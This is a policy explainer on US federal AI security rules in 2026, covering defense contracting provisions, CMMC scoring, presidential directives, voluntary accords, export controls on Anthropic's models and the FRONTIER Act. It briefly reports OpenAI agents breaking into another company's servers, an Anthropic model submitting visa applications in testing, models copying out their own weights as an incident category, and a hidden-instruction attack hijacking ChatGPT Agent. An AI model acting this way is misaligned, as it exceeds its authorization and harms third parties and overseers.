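The policy must also cover security throughout a system's life, standards for testing and monitoring, and staff training. The Secretary also had to review the department's current practices and report to Congress by August 31, 2026. The report had to assess models from foreign countries of concern and AI software that staff use without authorization.

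Section 1513 is the provision that covers contractors. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), the Secretary must develop a framework of cyber and physical security practices for AI that the department acquires. The framework must address insider threats, counterfeit parts, poisoned data, tampering, theft and accidental exposure, as well as how contractors monitor their systems and report incidents. As far as possible, the department must draw on documents such as NIST's SP 800 series and extend its existing programs.

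Section 1513 ties the level of protection to the harm that would follow if someone stole or altered the AI, whereas most contract security rules tie it to the sensitivity of the government's information. The framework must prioritize the most capable systems, and its strictest tier must offer protection similar to that of national security systems. A commercial model trained entirely on public web pages could therefore need strong protection.

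#### Who is covered

The section applies to any company that develops, deploys, stores or hosts covered AI under a contract or other agreement with the Defense Department. Covered AI means a system the department has acquired, along with the components involved in developing and deploying it. These components include source code, model weights, training data, details of methods, and the software used to test whether the system is trustworthy.

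If a frontier developer sells the Army access to its current model, the section appears to cover that model's weights and training code, even on the developer's own servers. It probably doesn't cover the model's unreleased successor, because the Army hasn't acquired it. The two models may share a cluster and much of their code, though, so the developer might end up protecting both.

The definition covers a company that makes an agreement with the department, so it is harder to apply to a developer that sells only through another company. The contract rules would have to specify whether the main contractor must pass the requirements down to its suppliers.

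#### How it becomes binding, and at what cost

None of this binds contractors yet. The Secretary must first amend the department's purchasing rules (the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement, or DFARS) or take similar action. Crowell & Moring expects the framework to enter both DFARS and the department's existing certification program (*CMMC for AI?*, 2026).

The Secretary must tailor the requirements to the work each company does, so a firm that only stores a model might face fewer of them than the firm that trained it. The Secretary must also weigh how much the requirements would slow AI development against how much they would reduce security risks. This is sensible, but it gives a Secretary who cares mainly about speed a legal reason to require little.

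Section 1513 sets no deadline for the framework or the contract rules, but the framework must include its own timetable. The only fixed date was June 16, 2026, when a progress update to Congress was due.

### What the Pentagon has issued since

The department doesn't seem to have published a policy under section 1512 or a framework under section 1513. The updates and reports go to congressional committees, which don't have to release them, so the department may have done more than the public record shows. In August, about three weeks before the section 1512 report was due, the Washington Examiner commentary *The Pentagon is cutting red tape* described it as still to come.

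The department has been clearer that it prioritizes speed. In *The NDAA*, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) contrast section 1513's balancing of costs with an AI strategy memo that Secretary Pete Hegseth issued on January 9, 2026. In the memo, Hegseth declares that "speed wins" and accepts the risks of "imperfect alignment" as smaller than those of moving too slowly. Basumallik et al. suggest that Congress may need to persist to get a serious analysis of dangers such as tampering.

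Two other sections of the act affect suppliers. Section 1532 bars the department from using or buying AI from DeepSeek and certain other foreign sources, with case-by-case waivers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). Section 1533 creates a team to assess the AI models the department uses, including their security. Basumallik and colleagues note that the team has until June 2027 to finish its assessment framework and until January 2028 to assess major systems. A "major" system has at least 500 users a year in the department, so a powerful model available to only 50 analysts could be exempt from the mandatory assessment.

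The department is already buying AI without waiting for these rules. In May 2026, it announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to put their AI on its classified networks, Vincent (2026) reports in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*.

### The certification that already exists

Since the end of 2017, a standard DFARS clause has required contractors that hold controlled unclassified information (sensitive but not secret material, such as technical drawings) to follow SP 800-171. The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) program adds a way to check that they do. The program's final rule, 32 CFR Part 170, took effect in December 2024, and a second final rule began adding CMMC requirements to contracts in November 2025. The requirements bind companies whose contracts include them.

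| Level | What it protects | Requirements | Who does the assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic contract information that isn't meant for the public | 15 | The company, every year |
| 2 | Controlled unclassified information | The 110 in Revision 2 of SP 800-171 | The company or an outside assessor, depending on the contract, every three years |
| 3 | The same kind of information in the most sensitive programs | The 110, plus 24 from SP 800-172 | An outside assessor for the 110, then government assessors, every three years |

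At every level, a senior official of the company must also affirm each year that it still complies.

The rules phase in these requirements over three years. Self-assessments at Levels 1 and 2 came first, on November 10, 2025. Outside assessments at Level 2 were scheduled to start on November 10, 2026, and Level 3 requirements on November 10, 2027. All applicable contracts are due to include a CMMC requirement from November 10, 2028. A company bidding for new work in December 2026 may therefore need an outside assessor's certificate where a self-assessment would have been enough in October.

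The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) covers the systems that handle the government's information and the systems that protect them. A developer that keeps controlled information off its training cluster can usually leave the cluster out of the assessment, even if the cluster holds its most valuable weights. A company could therefore have a valid certificate for its contracts office and weak security around its models. Contracts solely for commercial off-the-shelf products are exempt from CMMC.

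### Why a score of 105 can fail

A Level 2 assessment starts at 110 points. The assessor subtracts 5, 3 or 1 for each unmet requirement, depending on its importance, and a company that meets almost none of them can score as low as −203.

Suppose a firm meets every requirement except 3.5.3, multifactor login. The rule has a special scale for this one:

- If the firm has no multifactor login, it loses 5 points and scores 110 − 5 = 105.
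- If it uses multifactor login for remote and privileged users but not for everyone else, it loses 3 points and scores 107.

A company with some gaps can get a conditional certificate if it scores at least 88 points, or 80% of the total. It then has 180 days to fix the gaps, but it can generally postpone only requirements worth 1 point. The main exception is for encryption that works but lacks federal validation. The firm's gap in multifactor login loses it 3 or 5 points. Its score is well above 88 in either case, but it can't get even a conditional certificate until it fixes the problem, because it can't postpone a requirement worth that much.

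Another firm could miss 22 minor requirements, score exactly 88, and get a conditional certificate, provided none of the 22 is among the few that the rule doesn't allow firms to postpone. The difference is reasonable because a thief with a stolen password can exploit the missing second factor immediately, while many of the minor gaps would help him only after he got in.

The requirement is also weaker than the one for federal employees. SP 800-171 calls for multifactor login that resists replay, meaning an attacker can't record a login and reuse it. A six-digit code from an app can satisfy this, so a contractor can earn all 110 points without phishing-resistant login.

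### What happened when contractors graded themselves

Before CMMC, the department mostly took contractors' word that they followed SP 800-171. Its inspector general examined nine contractors for *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information on Contractor-Owned Networks and Systems* (2019) and found that they had not consistently put the required controls in place. The problems included missing multifactor login, weak passwords, unfixed vulnerabilities and poor control over who had access.

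The academic and research contractors in the inspector general's 2022 audit resemble AI developers more closely, since they create military technology as well as handle information about it. All ten contractors that the auditors assessed had a contractual duty to protect this information, but four did not enforce multifactor login or strong passwords. The auditors also found unencrypted hard drives and weak protection for data on removable media.

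These audits are the best evidence on self-attestation, but they are small. The auditors did not choose contractors at random, so nobody can use the results to calculate what share of all contractors fall short. The audits also predate CMMC's annual affirmations. They do show that a binding clause didn't by itself get even basic, familiar controls such as multifactor login into place.

One fraud case shows how far a contractor's reported score can be from its real one. In March 2025 the defense contractor MORSECORP agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle claims about its cybersecurity. According to the Justice Department, the company reported a score of 104, close to the maximum, in January 2021. In July 2022 an outside consultant told the company that its score was −142, but it didn't correct the figure in the government's database until June 2023, three months after the government subpoenaed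 it. Prosecutors pursue the worst cases, so this one is not typical.

This evidence also strengthens the case for auditing the civilian software attestations that the White House budget office stopped requiring in January 2026.

The department estimated that a small company would spend about $105,000 over three years on a Level 2 certification, which requires an outside assessment, compared with about $37,000 for a self-assessment. It left out the cost of the controls because companies were already supposed to have them. For a start-up with one small defense contract, the extra cost of certification could make the work not worth doing. It makes sense to let such companies assess themselves when they hold less sensitive information, but not when they hold a model that a foreign intelligence service would want.

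### The intelligence agencies

Classified information falls under separate, binding rules, not CMMC. A contractor that stores it on its premises needs a facility clearance, cleared staff and government approval for each classified computer system. Agencies choose controls for national security systems from NIST's SP 800-53, following an instruction from the Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body.

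The fiscal 2026 act has several AI provisions for the intelligence agencies, including section 6604, which calls for guidelines requiring them to remove DeepSeek from their systems. Sections 6602 and 6603 deal with contracts and testing. According to the Congressional Research Service, section 6602 requires the intelligence community's chief information officer and chief AI officer to identify commonly used AI systems that other agencies in the community could reuse, and then to adopt policies and contract terms that support reuse. A developer that sells an analysis tool to one agency may be asked to accept terms that let several others use it. Sharing would save each agency from buying the same product, but a flaw or a poisoned update could reach all of them.

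Section 6603 concerns publicly available models in classified environments. It also calls for policies on testing standards for common uses of AI, covering qualities such as performance, safety, fairness, lawfulness and trustworthiness. These tests could show that a model summarizes intercepted messages accurately, but they would reveal little about how well its developer protected the weights, which is a concern of section 6601.

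Sections 6602 and 6603 are binding on the intelligence agencies, and companies will feel them only through contracts.

### The President's memorandum on vendor control

On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum that could change defense AI contracts sooner than section 1513 does. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) replaces the Biden administration's memorandum on the same subject. It is final and directs the military, the intelligence agencies and others that use national security systems, but it doesn't bind companies directly.

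Under section 2, agencies must make sure that no company or adversary can block, disable or degrade an AI system that the military depends on. A company also may not materially modify the system without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies are to ensure this through contract clauses or other means. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) expects the memorandum's main principles to become contract requirements.

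Section 3 requires agency heads to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have repeatedly shown a pattern of conduct inconsistent with section 2. This includes work the companies do as subcontractors. An agency head can grant a waiver for up to a year where national security requires it, and must report the waiver to the White House within 30 days.

The memorandum's ground for termination is conduct inconsistent with the policies in section 2. *AI: The Washington Report* (Hecht, Barron and Teo, 2026) describes it more broadly, as conduct inconsistent with the administration's policies. The section 2 policies are still broad, because they include reliability and security but also a ban on using AI to censor speech or embed ideological bias. A company may not be able to predict what an official will regard as bias.

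The memorandum followed a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic over limits on military uses of its Claude models. Anthropic was not among the eight companies in the May agreements, Vincent reported. In September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that the majority accepted the argument that the company's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk.

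#### Control by the customer and security for the developer

The government has good reason to want this control, because a commander can't plan an operation around software that a supplier might switch off. But the same control can delay security fixes. If a developer discovers that attackers can hijack its model, it needs to fix the problem quickly, and a significant fix might count as a material modification that needs approval. A workable contract would approve emergency patches in advance and let the agency test them before they reach its most sensitive systems.

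The memorandum also complicates hardware attestation, one of the better ways to protect weights. Under hardware attestation, the developer's key server releases the key that decrypts the model, so the developer can shut off the model by withholding the key. An agency following section 2 would want to run the key server itself, and the developer would then have to trust the agency to guard the weights.

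#### Security work with autumn deadlines

Two less noticed paragraphs address security directly. The Director of National Intelligence, the Secretary of Defense and the NSA's director had until October 3, 2026, a period of 120 days, to develop a strategy and guidance that set baseline AI security practices across the national security agencies. By the same date, the Defense Department, acting through the NSA, and the Director of National Intelligence were to submit standard methods for testing AI, including high-security systems. The methods can be classified where appropriate, and White House officials review both documents before publication.

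Neither document seems to be public. If the baseline practices resemble what Congress wanted in section 1513, the department could use them as a first draft of its framework. The department would still have to change its contract rules before those practices bound a supplier.

### Two bills on reporting stolen weights

The standard DFARS clause already requires contractors to report a cyber incident within 72 hours if it affects covered defense information or the systems holding it. The theft of a commercial model's weights from a separate research cluster might not qualify. Two separate Senate bills with matching deadlines would close this gap. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, backs both.

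Gillibrand introduced the first, S. 4656, on June 2, 2026, and the Senate referred it to the Armed Services Committee. She and Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, put forward the second in October. Both are only proposals. The table draws on the text of the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) and on Vincent's account of the October bill.

| | S. 4656 | October bill |
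|---|---|---|
| Title | Secure and Accountable Military AI Act | Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act |
| Companies covered | Those supplying a model that the Secretary designates as a frontier model | Those with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more, with further conditions |
| How the duty takes effect | A clause in new contracts, and in existing ones within 90 days | Regulations within 180 days |
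| Theft of weights | Report within 72 hours of discovery | Report within 72 hours of discovery |
| Serious flaws or worrying model behavior | Report within 7 days | Report within 7 days |
| Routine disclosure | None in the incident section | Security practices and who can reach the weights, with the company certifying accuracy at least every 90 days |
| Other subjects | Limits on autonomous weapons, nuclear targeting and domestic surveillance | Voluntary security guidance |

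S. 4656 defines an incident broadly, to include attempts to steal weights, poisoned training data, foreign agents who infiltrate a company's staff, and a model that tries to copy out its own weights. Contractors must report incidents involving any model they develop, not just those they sell to the Pentagon. A contractor whose unreleased commercial model was stolen would therefore have to report the theft, which section 1513 probably wouldn't require.

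In OpenAI's July 2026 breakout, its agents entered another company's servers without permission. This would probably count as "unauthorized autonomous action", and OpenAI would have seven days to report it. If the agents had also broken into a system containing model weights, OpenAI would have 72 hours.

The bill is less clear about which time limit applies to a newly discovered flaw that could let someone extract weights. One part of the definition applies the 72-hour limit to credible evidence of such a vulnerability, while another applies the seven-day limit to material vulnerabilities. A cautious company would use the shorter limit. The Secretary would have to issue guidance with examples, which could settle the question.

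The October bill would require more of companies before anything goes wrong. A list of everyone with access to model weights would help the Pentagon look for foreign recruits, and repeated certification would make it harder to leave an old claim uncorrected for a year, as MORSECORP did. But the list would be very valuable to a foreign intelligence service, so the department would have to protect it at least as well as the developers protect their weights. The certifications would still be self-attestations, which the audits give little reason to rely on unless somebody checks them.

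The $100 million threshold exempts small suppliers. It should cover the largest laboratories, because four frontier companies signed Pentagon contracts in 2025 worth up to $200 million each, according to Vincent. But if the final rule counted money paid instead of a contract's ceiling, a company might stay below the threshold for some time.

### The fiscal 2027 authorization act

Congress could add to these requirements before the end of the year. The House Armed Services Committee released the final version of the next defense authorization act on December 8, 2026. Smith (2026) reported in *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA* that the bill had not become law by that evening and that the House Rules Committee planned to take it up the next day. Smith also reported that the two chambers seemed to have different plans for the bill, because the Senate wanted to combine it with other legislation,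 including a government funding bill.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) includes section 234, a pilot program for automated data security tools for AI systems. These tools search for sensitive data, identify who can access it and flag weak protection. They could help the department find training datasets that too many people can change. A pilot would not set a security standard for contractors.

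An earlier version from May, the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, went further on incidents. It proposed a program to report, track and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities in the department, including those that arise during development and procurement. The committee's summary describes the program as covering AI systems "within the Department of Defense", so a theft from a developer's own research cluster would be left to measures like the two Senate bills. The bill also proposed a framework for approving and deploying new AI models quickly on the department's platforms. Committee proposals can change or disappear in negotiations between the House and Senate, so contractors should wait for the enacted text before planning around either one.

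## What applies to developers that do not sell to the government?

A frontier developer with no government contracts has almost no federal duty to protect its model weights. As of December 2026, no federal statute or regulation specifies how such a company must store them or how its engineers must log in. It can follow NIST's guidelines, let the government test its models and hire outside auditors, but is not required to do so. Most of the federal rules that do bind it were written to address other problems.

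| Source | Legal force | What it requires or asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Export regulations and letters | Binding | Limits on who may receive a technology; no general standard for guarding weights |
| Federal Trade Commission Act | Binding | Honest claims about security and reasonable care with customers' data |
| California's frontier AI law | Binding on the largest developers, under state law | A published plan for securing unreleased weights, which the company must follow |
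| Framework under Executive Order 14409 | Voluntary and unpublished | Early government access to models that are good at hacking |
| CAISI testing agreements | Voluntary | Access for government testers |
| White House accord of September 2026 | Voluntary | Controls on models, audits and board oversight |
| Guidance from NIST, the NSA and CISA | Voluntary | Most of the detailed security advice |

### The duties that already bind

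The FTC can act against both careless handling of customers' data and deceptive claims about security. This authority helps customers whose conversations leak, but it is much less useful if a spy copies an unreleased model and no customer loses anything.

Two disclosure rules could also apply. A 2023 Securities and Exchange Commission rule requires public companies to disclose a cyber incident within four business days of deciding it is material to investors. A 2022 law will require critical infrastructure companies to report major incidents to CISA within 72 hours, but in late September 2026 companies were still preparing for the rules that put it into effect. The law might cover a large AI developer as part of the information technology sector.

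Trade-secret law gives developers an incentive to protect their weights but doesn't require them to. A company can claim a trade secret only if it took reasonable measures to keep the information secret, so careless storage could weaken its case against a thief.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, fills part of the gap by requiring the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company secures unreleased weights against theft and tampering by insiders and outsiders. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. But each company writes its own framework, so it can make compliance easier by promising less, and a theft of weights counts as a reportable incident only if it results in death or injury. Pillsbury notes that New York has also legislated on frontier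 models. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), lawmakers behind three state laws called the summer's reports of AI agents hacking companies a "warning shot".

### What Executive Order 14409 directs

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, is final and binds federal agencies, not companies. He postponed a planned signing in May, reportedly after technology executives objected, and the version he signed is narrower, according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026). The table follows the official text in the Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

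| Task | Who does it | Deadline in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Create a classified test of models' hacking abilities | Treasury, the NSA and CISA, consulting NIST and White House officials | August 1 |
| Design a voluntary framework for sharing models | The same agencies | August 1 |
| Form a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities | Treasury, consulting the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA | July 2 |
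| Issue directives to protect civilian agencies, and help critical infrastructure get defensive tools | CISA | July 2 |
| Prioritize the defense of military and other national security systems | Defense Department and the Committee on National Security Systems | July 2 |
| Look for grant money for AI that detects vulnerabilities | OMB | July 2 |
| Expand hiring of cybersecurity specialists | Office of Personnel Management | August 1 |
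| Prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers | Attorney General | None |

A "covered frontier model" is one whose hacking abilities pass a threshold in the classified test. The NSA's director decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials. Under this order, a developer has to ask the government whether its model is covered, whereas many laws define frontier models by the computing power used in training, which a company can calculate for itself. The definition covers only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking wouldn't qualify.

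Suppose a developer is finishing a model that is unusually good at finding software flaws. Under the voluntary framework, the developer could ask the government whether the model is covered. If it is, the developer could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", which the developer and the government would choose together. A trusted partner might be a security company or an electric utility that wants to fix its own software before attackers get a similar tool. The order sets no waiting period between the release to trusted partners and a public release.

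The clearinghouse deals with the software flaws that such models find. It is meant to confirm that reported flaws are real, decide which patches are most urgent, and coordinate scanning so that groups don't duplicate work. AI companies and critical infrastructure operators take part voluntarily. A developer benefits as a user of the patched software, but taking part doesn't require it to improve its own security.

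The order's security terms are also narrow. They make government access to a covered model subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. The natural reading is that these requirements protect the developer's model while the government has access to it. They don't set a standard for the developer's own training cluster. The order also leaves open whether a company shares a model through a restricted interface or hands over the weights, which would be riskier for the company.

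Under its final clause, nothing in Section 3 authorizes mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. The clause limits only that section, so agencies keep the powers they have under other laws. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export law to impose a license requirement on Anthropic.

### A framework that nobody outside can read

On August 4, three days after the deadline, the White House discussed the framework with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others. There was no plan to publish the details, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026). The administration reportedly finalized the framework that month. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller laboratories were unhappy. Companies that weren't at the meeting can't easily prepare for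 terms they haven't seen.

In *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a group of policy advocates asked Trump on September 9 to release the framework publicly and argued that the government should develop it transparently.

The government has good reason to keep the test itself secret, since publishing it would help developers train models to score just below the threshold. But it could publish other parts of the framework, such as how long it keeps access, how it protects a shared model and how companies become trusted partners, because these wouldn't reveal any test questions.

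Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework "voluntary" in name only. That overstates its legal effect, because a developer can still release a model without asking anyone. But the criticism is fair about the pressure on companies, which had just watched the government force Anthropic to switch off two products. A company planning an expensive release has good reason to stay on friendly terms with the government.

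### CAISI's testing agreements

CAISI already had its own agreements with developers before the order. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first two in August 2024, when CAISI was still called the AI Safety Institute. According to a news report carried by techyes, they agreed to give the institute access to major new models before and after release, and the institute said it and its British counterpart would suggest safety improvements. In May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

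The tests focus on abilities that matter to national security, such as hacking and help with biological or chemical weapons. Developers often remove some safeguards from the versions they give CAISI, because testers learn little about what a model could do if it refuses to answer. These versions would be especially useful to a thief, so the testers' security matters too.

Sometimes the testers find ordinary security flaws. In September 2025, OpenAI described two that CAISI had discovered in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker could combine them with hidden instructions to the agent to take over the computer it was using and impersonate the user on websites where she had logged in. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

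The public descriptions of the CAISI agreements cover testing and joint research, but not minimum protections for weights or rules for staff logins. The full agreements aren't public and may contain confidentiality terms for what the two sides share. A developer can sign one and still store its weights carelessly. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* lists partnerships with CAISI as an existing building block of a federal safety framework. That fairly describes the testing, but a framework would still need security requirements.

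### The September accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump published a short agreement with six companies. News reports and commentators call it either the White House Accord on Super Intelligence or the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

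Companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release. They cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should ensure that models don't hack or access systems in unintended ways.
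2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that problems get fixed.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. The accord says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations.

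None of the four layers directly addresses the theft of weights by a person, such as a recruited engineer with a hard drive. The control on unintended access would help if an AI agent tried to reach the weights, as OpenAI's agents reached stored secrets in July. Voluntary commitments made in 2023 were more explicit. Seven companies promised that July to invest in cybersecurity and insider-threat safeguards to protect unreleased weights, and eight more joined in September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Of the new accord's six signatories, all but xAI had made that promise.

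#### The first deadlines

The September text had no dates, but on December 3 the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on some. Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
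| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

Hiring an auditor is much easier than passing an audit, and the companies have no deadline for finishing one. They also have to monitor how models behave in "critical areas". Faisal (2026) pointed out in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that nobody has defined this term. The companies will now communicate with the task force through the Frontier Model Forum, an existing industry group.

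#### What "morally binding" amounts to

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that it creates no new legal duties and that the White House announced no way to enforce it. A company that misses the December deadline risks only embarrassment and perhaps the President's anger.

A promise made at the White House can still become legally enforceable if a company repeats it to customers or investors. If a developer told customers that an independent auditor had checked its controls when none had, the FTC could treat that as deception. A false statement to investors could violate securities law. However, when Trump listed the agencies that would pursue misuse of AI, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA but, as Duball noted, not the FTC.

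In October, the task force told AI companies to report and immediately fix any rogue behavior by their products. It was responding to an incident in which an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during testing, according to a State Department spokesman cited in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). Like the task force's other warnings to companies, this one carries no clear penalty.

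#### Is self-regulation enough?

Supporters value the accord partly because it isn't regulation. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) called it in many ways a positive step toward self-regulation, although it leaves other questions unanswered. David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, said the companies were "accepting responsibility". The heads of two signatories were more cautious. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Anthropic's Dario Amodei called it only "a start", and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg told reporters much the same.

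Alex Pascal, executive director of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, rejects the approach. He told NPR that the only way to reduce the risks is through legal liability, regulation and changing the race between companies, whose unsafe decisions harm the public. Some people are already trying to hold OpenAI liable for the Hugging Face break-in through a class action based partly on California's computer-crime law, according to a Wired report cited by Duball.

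The record of the 2023 commitments supports the critics, at least on security. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed about keeping their promises. The average was 53% overall but only 17% on protecting model weights, where 11 companies scored zero. Because the scores measure disclosure, a company with a low score may still have good security, but outsiders have little reason for confidence in a pledge they can't check.

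An outside auditor could improve on this because it can examine security measures that a company would be unwise to publish. How much it would help depends on details that the companies haven't settled publicly. An auditor that examines only model behavior will learn little about who can copy the weights. If an auditor can't publish its findings, they will mostly inform the board that hired it.

### How Commerce switched off two models

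The most forceful federal action against a private developer in 2026 used export controls. On June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a license to export or transfer Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any foreign person, including the company's own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

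Under Part 744 of the export regulations, the Commerce Department can inform a particular company that it needs a license for something that would not otherwise require one. Lawyers call this notice an "is informed" letter. The requirement is binding immediately, and the department doesn't have to propose a rule or wait for comments first. Willful violations of export law can bring up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine.

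Anthropic turned off both models for every customer that day and left its other models running. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. The company had reviewed a demonstration in which the method uncovered a few minor, known vulnerabilities, and said other public models could find them without a bypass.

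The letter did give a general reason. Lutnick was worried that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models, according to Kim (2026), who cites Reuters in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'*. Both descriptions can be right, since a company may know whom the government fears without knowing what evidence the government has. The public couldn't read the letter until Bloomberg published it on June 16.

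Anthropic's senior technical staff met Commerce officials. Mayer Brown reported that by the end of June, the department had allowed the company to release the models to specific trusted partners. The department then withdrew the controls, and Anthropic restored access on July 1. Zafar (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* that the department never explained the controls.

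#### What the episode shows about identity checks

The letter's coverage depended on nationality, so it included a French citizen in Chicago but not an American in Paris. Anthropic couldn't check nationality quickly, since a billing or internet address suggests only where a customer is.

Checking passports would solve only part of this, because many people reach a model through another company's product. The developer may see only one business account, even if thousands of people it can't identify use the model through that account. The business would have to check its own users and vouch for them. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls for evaluating users' nationality.

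Foreign staff are easier to identify but harder to exclude. Export law has long treated sharing controlled technology with a foreign colleague in the United States as an export, so defense and chip companies are used to recording citizenship. But at a frontier developer, the team that would have to fix the problem the government is worried about may include foreign engineers.

The exemption for named partners was workable because a short list of organizations is much easier to verify than the general public. Developers probably don't need to collect every customer's nationality in case another letter arrives. They could prepare with less effort by keeping a group of verified customers whose access they can preserve while shutting off the rest.

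#### What it shows about existing powers

The episode also shows that the government can already stop a private developer from offering a model, at least temporarily, though the extent of that power is less clear. One question, raised in an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, is whether a company exports anything when a person abroad sends a prompt and receives a reply, since the model itself never leaves the server. Mayer Brown called it unprecedented for the government to apply export controls to models and to access to them. Commerce withdrew the controls within three weeks, which ended the dispute before the question was settled.

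If a court decided that a model's replies aren't exports, the government would still have a strong claim to control the weights, since sending them abroad transfers the technology itself. That control would protect against a sale or a careless transfer, but it would do little about theft, because spies would ignore the licensing requirement.

The Commerce Department could require better security as a condition of export licenses. It planned something similar in January 2025 with a rule on AI chips and model weights, which tied some permissions for overseas data centers to security requirements. In May 2025, the department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. Conditions in one company's license would be a poor substitute for a published standard, because competitors wouldn't have to meet them and might never learn what they were.

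## What would the bills in Congress make compulsory?

Congress has not yet passed a bill that turns any of the voluntary promises into legal duties. The main proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026). It would make large developers publish a plan for protecting their unreleased weights, follow it, and pay outsiders to check that they do. It would leave most of the details of security to a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security.

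Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23 with two more sponsors from each party, after releasing a draft of the much broader Great American AI Act in June. The OpenAI breakout was in the news the week they introduced the bill, and one sponsor, Erin Houchin, argued that such incidents shouldn't "stay behind closed doors" (Representative Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

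### Which companies the FRONTIER Act covers

A company becomes a frontier developer under the bill when it trains, or starts to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Computing for later fine-tuning counts toward the total. Most duties then depend on the company's revenue and AI spending, including those of its affiliates, over the previous 36 months:

- A large developer had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI.
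- A very large developer had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI.

A company has to pass both tests for its group. The lower thresholds average out to about $17 million in revenue and $333 million in spending a year. The five companies below are invented.

| Company | Revenue, 36 months | AI spending, 36 months | Largest training run | Status under the bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
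| Alder | $40 million | $3 billion | 2 × 10²⁶ | Frontier developer, but not large: too little revenue |
| Birch | $900 million | $1 billion | 3 × 10²⁶ | Large |
| Cedar | $30 billion | $9 billion | 5 × 10²⁶ | Large, but not very large: too little spending |
| Dogwood | $12 billion | $25 billion | 10²⁷ | Very large |
| Elm | $200 billion | $15 billion | 8 × 10²⁵ | Not covered: its models are too small |

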